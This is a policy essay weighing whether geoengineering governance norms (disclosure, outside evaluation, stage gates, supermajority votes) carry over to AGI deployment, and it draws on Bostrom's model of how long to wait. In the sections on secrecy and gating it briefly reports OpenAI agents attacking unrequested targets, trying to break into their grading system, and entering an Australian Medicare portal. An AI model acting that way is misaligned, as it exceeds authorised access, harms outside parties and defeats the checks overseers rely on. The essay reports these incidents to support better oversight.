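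The gap between private and public interests makes this worse. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept even more risk. A founder who takes the gamble risks only their own life, while humanity also risks all its later generations, and the founder would get a far larger share of the gains than most people. A country that cools the planet also has selfish reasons, but its own citizens would live with the resulting climate.

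AI training is easier to hide than solar geoengineering, and of the differences between them, this one gives the most reason to doubt that a shared procedure could work. Nobody could hide an aerosol fleet, but a company could train a dangerous system in a data centre that also runs shopping websites. Bostrom fears that countries might sign a pause and then cheat, or accuse one another of cheating. The biggest data centres would still be hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, even if outsiders couldn't tell what the chips were doing. Bostrom suggests that during a short pause, inspectors could verify that the biggest AI centres were idle, which is much simpler than checking what a busy one is computing.

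### What a year of waiting costs

The harm of waiting is potentially much larger for AGI. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day add up to about 62 million a year, compared with the roughly 400,000 that Harding and colleagues estimated for each degree of cooling forgone. Launching AGI would not stop all of these deaths immediately. Bostrom notes that medical advances from near-AGI systems would still need long clinical trials and time to reach most of the world. He expects much more from superintelligence, but factories and hospitals would still take time to build.

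Even if AGI would end all deaths at once, which is a generous assumption, about 0.75% of the people now alive would die during a year's delay. Counting only people alive today, if the launch might kill everyone, a year of safety work is worth the delay when it lowers that risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A three-month review would need to lower it by about 0.2 points. For example, a review that lowered the risk from 10% to 9% would justify more than a year of delay.

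Bostrom's own models make waiting look more expensive. He sets the death rate before AGI at one in forty, or 2.5% a year, to match an average of 40 remaining years. That is more than three times the share of people who actually die each year, because most deaths will come later, when today's young people are old. In his model the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

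where *p* is the chance of catastrophe if someone launches now, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AGI. If the initial risk is 20% and halves every year, his figures give a wait of about 2.6 years, by which time the risk is 3.4%. With the actual present death rate, the wait is more than four years and the final risk is about 1%.

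These waits are still short, and for many other settings Bostrom finds that the best wait is a few months or none. If safety work hardly reduces the risk, waiting gains little, and if it reduces the risk very quickly, a short wait is enough. He also expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system, so he recommends building AGI quickly and then pausing before full deployment. A decision-making body would have to be ready by then. It could review the decision while companies were still building AGI, just as it could review solar geoengineering while engineers built the aircraft for aerosols, but it may have much less time.

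Even with a 97% limit on acceptable risk, a review could be useful. The limit comes from a choice between launching now and never launching, and a review lies between those two. It also ignores the people who would otherwise be born. Yudkowsky and Soares think that extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. William Saunders, who used to work at OpenAI, writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that even a one in a thousand chance of doom is probably too high. Nobody knows who is right, and that uncertainty is a reason to have a procedure for deciding. A country that causes a drought can pay compensation, and voters can change a policy that turns out badly, but neither would be possible after an extinction.

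But a high chance of extinction also strengthens the case for blocking others by force. If a company were about to launch a system that would almost certainly kill everyone, few people would insist on a treaty before anyone stopped it. So the danger that gives builders a reason to get permission also gives others an excuse to stop them without permission. That excuse is much stronger for a government that shuts down a data centre in its own territory, under its own laws, than for a rival company that uses an untested AGI to shut it down.

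### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Many people in AI who accept most of this still say that restraint is pointless, because if they stop, somebody less careful will build AGI instead. This argument is currently weak for aerosols. No large country is deploying them, so a country that refrains is probably preventing deployment rather than leaving it to someone else. The argument is stronger for AGI companies, because their rivals are close behind.

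However, a company can't fully rely on both this reply and the one about preventable deaths. If others will build AGI soon anyway, a company that stops delays the cures by at most the length of its lead, which Bostrom puts at months. If it is so far ahead that stopping would delay the cures by decades, nobody else is about to build AGI, and the company has time to ask for permission.

Even if rivals are close, winning the race may not reduce the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless company's AGI would have a 20% chance of killing everyone and a careful company's would have a 15% chance. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it launches first and the careless company launches later, people have to survive both, and the total risk is 32%. Launching first lowers the risk to 15% only if the careful company's AGI prevents the other launch.

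The racing reply therefore depends on what the winner does next, which for Yudkowsky and Soares is a pivotal act. One reader of Critch's post suggested that a safe AGI could do something milder, such as help people develop vaccines against new viruses, deter attacks or make agreements easier. If these measures cut the risk from the careless company's AGI from 20% to 5%, the total risk would be about 19%, barely better than staying out.

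Racing may also make every company less careful. Suppose the careful company can stop its rival if it wins, but has only a 60% chance of winning. The total risk is then 17%, 3 points lower than if it stayed out. If competition leads both companies to skip some tests, and this adds more than 3 points to the risk from each, entering the race increases the total risk. Nobody can measure these quantities well, and the company's own staff are badly placed to estimate them, for the same reasons that a would-be deployer is a poor judge of how long a review is worth waiting for.

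The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a useful precedent. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. His fear was reasonable in 1939, and he was unusual in checking whether it was still true. Saunders draws the same lesson, saying that if he had joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, he would have wanted to leave once Hitler was no longer likely to get the bomb.

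A company that builds AGI because of its rivals should therefore be able to say what evidence about those rivals would make it stop. It should also want an agreement that binds them. If each company would wait provided the others did, they mainly need a reliable way to check on one another. They also need someone to enforce the agreement if each would prefer to build even when the others wait. Either way, pointing to rivals does not justify building without conditions, because the company's objection is only that restraint by one actor achieves too little.

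Bostrom describes some ways a pause could work. A leading company could use its lead to take extra precautions, and the pause would end automatically when a competitor caught up. If the evidence of danger was strong, the competitor might agree to pause too. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work could move to less scrupulous countries or secret military programmes, and a temporary ban could become permanent because the right time to end it never seems to come.

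These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, and a company may fairly oppose a pause that would stop only its own work. But if a company says it is building AGI because of its rivals, and then opposes every rule that would stop those rivals too, they are probably not the real reason.

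## Which procedural norms carry over to AGI

A company that backed binding rules for itself and its rivals would still have to say what those rules should be. Geoengineering scholars have been drafting candidate rules since 2009, and by December 2026 AI companies and governments had adopted weak versions of several. The ratings below depend on whether the reasons for a norm also hold for AGI, so a norm can apply fully even if nobody follows it.

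| Norm | AGI equivalent | Nearest practice | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interest | Public bodies regulate AGI for everyone's benefit | Companies that must weigh a public purpose against profit | In altered form, because sharing the technology would spread the danger |
| Participation | People everywhere have a say in whether and when anyone builds AGI | National laws, US–China talks and a mass petition | Intact, because AGI would affect everyone |
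| Disclosure | Developers publish their plans, risks and incidents | Risk reports with redactions | In altered form, because some results are instructions |
| Independent assessment | Outsiders judge the danger of each step | Evaluators working inside the companies | Intact, because developers are still poor judges of their own projects |
| Governance before deployment | An outside body must approve each dangerous step | The companies' own risk thresholds | In altered form, because the danger starts before release |
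| Supermajority vote | Three quarters must agree to go further, and one quarter can turn back | None | Not at all for a launch, which nobody can reverse |

### Profit and exclusive control

A company doesn't breach the public-interest norm merely by developing AGI for profit, since the Oxford group accepted private involvement under public regulation. Investors fund AI companies, as they do many new medicines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has confidentially submitted draft papers for a stock market listing, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and Elon Musk's xAI has raised $20 billion in one funding round.

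A regulator of AGI would have more to do than a regulator of aerosols, because someone would have to decide who gets access to the benefits and at what price. Aerosols would cool the air even for people who paid nothing, but a company with AGI could charge whatever it liked for a cure or refuse to sell it in some countries.

The nearest existing practice is Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue if the directors get that balance wrong, so a non-shareholder in Lagos who thinks their decisions endanger her life cannot.

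*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that competition can also serve the public. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices that are easy to copy, such as a longer safety report, but a rival would be slower to copy a six-month delay. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set this example, which makes others race too. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example.

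The early evidence favours Zvi. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Amodei called on the industry to slow down while METR was still doing this research, so any effect of his call would hardly have shown up yet.

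The presumption against exclusive control does not carry over well to AGI. The equivalent of the Human Genome Project's refusal to patent would be to publish the trained system so that anyone could run it. That could let thousands of people act alone, which would make the unilateralist's curse much worse.

For AGI, then, the norm has to mean that one company may hold the system as long as an outside body can overrule its decisions. Another of Amodei's reasons for keeping the technology in few hands is that authoritarian states must not build it first. That is a reason to withhold it from some governments, but not to prevent a public regulator from controlling it.

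### Who gets a say

The all-affected principle applies to AGI at least as strongly as to aerosols, since everyone would be within reach of a system that had escaped control. Amodei (2026) accepts part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and wants to slow development partly to leave time for public debate. This would give society a say in how people use AGI, but not necessarily in whether anyone builds it.

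Companies have mostly consulted the public about how AI should behave rather than whether to build AGI. In 2023, for example, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans which principles its chatbot should follow. Such consultation has the same flaw as asking reindeer herders whether a balloon would disturb their animals when they object to cooling the planet.

The American government's plans are limited in a similar way. In October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Force has 120 days to report, until around the start of February 2027. But its purpose is to ensure that the United States continues to lead the world in the technology, so the government is consulting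 people on how to lead after already deciding to do so.

Legislation comes closest to giving the public a real say, because voters can remove the people who pass it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require developers to publish how they evaluate catastrophic risks. But people abroad have no say in these laws, which also take time to pass. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, says companies should work together on voluntary standards in the meantime. That would be quicker, but the public would have no part in it.

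The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Talks between the two governments are useful for safety because their companies are the closest to building AGI. But the talks are a poor form of participation, because the two countries have only about a fifth of the world's people.

China also disputes its place in the American proposals. In Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called this an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The complaint is partly self-interested. But asking China only to sign limits that others have written would deny it a fair share in writing them, and China is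 one of the few countries that could ignore them.

The signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence want more public involvement than any of these arrangements provide. They call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. This would make public support a condition of development, whereas the Oxford Principles treat consent as an ideal. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates.

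The public might well agree with them. A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted a poll in which 64% of people thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The poll is better evidence of public opinion than the signatures, which come from people who chose to sign.

Like the 2010 biodiversity decision, the Statement is flawed because it gives nobody the job of judging when its conditions are met. It doesn't specify how much support counts as "strong", or in which countries that support is needed. If most Americans came to favour superintelligence and most Indians still opposed it, both sides could claim that the Statement supported them.

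Participation is also harder to organise for AGI because eight billion people can't settle the question in the few months that separate one company from its rivals. They could decide beforehand what a company would have to show before it launched. A representative sample of the world's people, as Lawford-Smith suggested for aerosols, could do this much faster than a treaty conference.

### What developers may keep secret

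Under the Oxford Principles, anyone who wants to keep research secret has to justify it, and national security does not count as a justification. AI companies withhold much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company withholds some information because it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing and training, because it is commercially sensitive.

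The first reason is stronger for AI than for aerosols, because a criminal who learned how to bypass an AI system's safeguards might need little more than a laptop. Publishing details can also speed up a race. Anthropic redacted much of METR's analysis of Anthropic's pace, and Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

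The Oxford group opposed keeping technical instructions secret, even for the mutated bird flu virus. That position would be hard to justify for a method of training dangerous AI, since nobody can withdraw the method once it is public and there may be no defence against it. So anyone who wants to publish technical instructions should bear the burden of proof.

Commercial sensitivity is a much weaker reason for secrecy than danger, but the same detail can be both dangerous and commercially valuable, and a company has an obvious reason to emphasise the danger. Someone outside the company therefore needs to read the passage and judge. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes an arrangement in which Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them in public without revealing what they hide. This keeps the useful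 part of the Oxford rule, because the company has to defend its redactions to a reader who knows what was removed.

METR's role was weaker when it reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. The report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including a survey about how staff used Anthropic's models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Amodei admitted the general problem in September, writing that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

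None of this excuses silence about incidents. In August 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, learned that one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It did not report this until 10 September, between ten days and nearly six weeks later. Security researchers often wait before publishing a flaw so the owner can fix it, but they tell the owner first. Telling Australian officials would not have shown anyone how to repeat the intrusion, and the officials couldn't investigate it until they knew about it.

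### Who assesses, and who can refuse

People who want a project to succeed are bad judges of its dangers, whether they are making particles or AI systems. Independent assessment is the norm that companies have done most to adopt. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By mid-October six people from METR had Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, though they may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Zvi approves of the commitment but thinks the companies are not delivering all the access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

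Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but the evaluators are less independent. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, while a bank's supervisor is chosen by an agency that can punish the bank. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess, which removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still want to be invited back.

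METR can at least publish its findings, which matters to a company that is about to sell shares to the public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing what Anthropic has written about chemical and biological weapons and needs the company's approval to publish.

The White House has encouraged assessment without requiring it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Under the accord, each company will set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports. The accord is voluntary and doesn't establish a government-appointed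 auditor or a single way of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

The signatories say that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Rayner and colleagues hoped that geoengineering rules would grow similarly from researchers' codes of conduct into binding regulation, but their principles are still voluntary after 17 years.

Illinois already has an audit law, so developers there can't treat outside checks as entirely voluntary. But Zvi worries that companies could satisfy an audit without changing what they do. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and kept another as its real policy. An auditor who checked only the first would learn little about how the company made its decisions.

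The arrangements differ most in who can stop a project after a bad assessment.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | Who can refuse permission |
|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic | Publish findings, with narrow redactions | Anthropic |
| White House accord | Report to a committee of the company's board | The company |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Examine a model before release, if the company agrees | The company |
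| Agency proposed by Amodei | Test models for four kinds of danger | The agency |
| Oxford stage gate | Question the researchers before each step | The reviewers |

Only the last two would have the power that the SPICE panel had over a test with a balloon and 150 litres of water, and neither exists for AI. Rayner and colleagues point to the European Union's procedure for genetically modified organisms as a model, in which an expert body assesses the risks and the European Commission and the member states then decide whether to authorise the organism. AI companies have started to build the first part of such a procedure, the risk assessment.

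According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei wants compulsory tests of AI models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, which could make the other dangers arrive sooner. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model, much as the American aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. Chief executives rarely ask for this kind of regulation, and it would burden Amodei's rivals as much as him.

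He also wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause by carelessness, even if they obeyed every regulation. Liability would suit an incident like the one in Australia, where a court could award damages. It would do much less to deter a company from taking a risk that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

AI assessments have inherited a gap from the Oxford Principles, covering the danger of acting but not the harm of waiting. Evaluators test whether a model could help make a weapon, but nobody asks them to estimate how many patients a six-month delay would harm. Without that estimate, an agency with the power to refuse could be blamed for an accident but not for a delay, and would probably refuse too often.

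### Where to put the gate

Governance before deployment requires a line between testing and deploying. Some aerosol tests clearly fall short of deployment, because a kilogram of particles can't change the climate. AI has no comparable safe quantity, and a test can harm outsiders. In July 2026, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei says the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that was grading their performance.

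Internal use carries a different danger, because a company could go a long way towards AGI without releasing anything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is delegating a growing share of its AI development to its own models, which may lead to a system that designs its successor without human help. The company says it has not reached that point. According to McCandlish, METR reached a similar conclusion in November but thought the pace could increase further by default.

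Training and internal use should count as deployment when the system can reach computers outside a sealed test or do much of the work of building the next system. The norm of review before deployment carries over to AGI only if the review happens before those steps. The June executive order covers models that are about to be released to the public, which is too late. The comparison with aircraft is misleading here too, because an aircraft that fails inspection can do no harm in its hangar, while an AI system could do harm before its release.

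Rayner and colleagues list signs that a technology will be hard to change later: heavy capital spending, boastful claims about performance, long lead times and uncontrolled release into the environment. AI shows all of them except long lead times, and its short lead times leave less time for review.

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have come too early to be useful, because studying the dangers of such weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers could learn a great deal from today's models if they had an extra year or two. He is probably right about what researchers could have learned in 2023, but research is only one reason to require approval early. Governments could also have used that time to set up a body with the power to refuse permission.

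Companies have their own gates, in the form of risk thresholds. They promise that when a model shows a dangerous ability, they will add safeguards before going further. OpenAI has also proposed safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case is much like the protocol that Oxford's researchers would write before each stage, but it is a stage gate only if somebody outside the company can reject it.

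Anthropic's experience shows what can happen when a company controls its own rule for pausing. It used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed the policy, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The change rests on the racing argument, which has some force. But rivals are close, so the promise lapses when the pressure to skip safeguards is greatest. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the company would judge that itself too.

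Proposals to slow everyone down at once avoid this problem. The Statement on Superintelligence would keep a prohibition in place until its two conditions were met. Amodei's "pacing" would let training continue but make companies take enough time to add safeguards and have outsiders confirm them. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Zvi asks him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. If a pause is only infeasible, governments should work on ways to verify one. If it is undesirable in itself, the case against it rests entirely on the harm of waiting, and a company that hopes to profit from not waiting is badly placed to make that case.

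### Voting on something that isn't a dial

Weitzman's theorem is about a level that countries can raise or lower, while a launch either happens or doesn't. A supermajority rule can still make sense for a yes-or-no choice. If each opponent would lose three times what each supporter would gain, the total gain still becomes positive at Weitzman's three-quarters threshold.

Someone who thinks that AGI will probably kill their children might put their loss at 99 times a supporter's gain. The same arithmetic then requires 99% in favour, so about 80 million people could block the launch. The rule becomes close to a veto, and good launches would hardly ever happen.

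People also disagree about AGI mainly because they disagree about the facts. A launch that kills everyone kills its supporters too, so a vote has to pool estimates of the danger more than count winners and losers. A supermajority rule helps when voters share a bias toward launching. Suppose twenty governments vote on a harmful launch, and hype gives each a 60% chance of wrongly supporting it. A simple majority approves the launch about 76% of the time, and a three-quarters majority only 13% of the time. But if the launch would be good and excessive fear holds each government's chance of supporting it to 60%, the three-quarters rule blocks it 87% of the time. Voters can't tell which mistake they are making, so the higher threshold is worth having only if a wrong launch is much worse than a wrong delay.

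The other half of Weitzman's rule, which lets one quarter of the voters lower the level again, has no equivalent for AGI. Nobody can reverse a launch, so a minority that lost the vote could not undo the decision later. This is the main reason to be wary of applying any voting rule to a launch, however high the threshold.

Weitzman's voting rule would suit decisions about the speed of development better. Amodei wants legal "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without people in control. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. Governments could set the date when developers may build such AIs, or a cap on the computing power used for training, and move it in small steps. If raising the cap took three quarters of the votes and lowering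 it took one quarter, the rule would work much as Weitzman intended, except that lowering the cap would slow the next system without removing the systems that companies had already trained.
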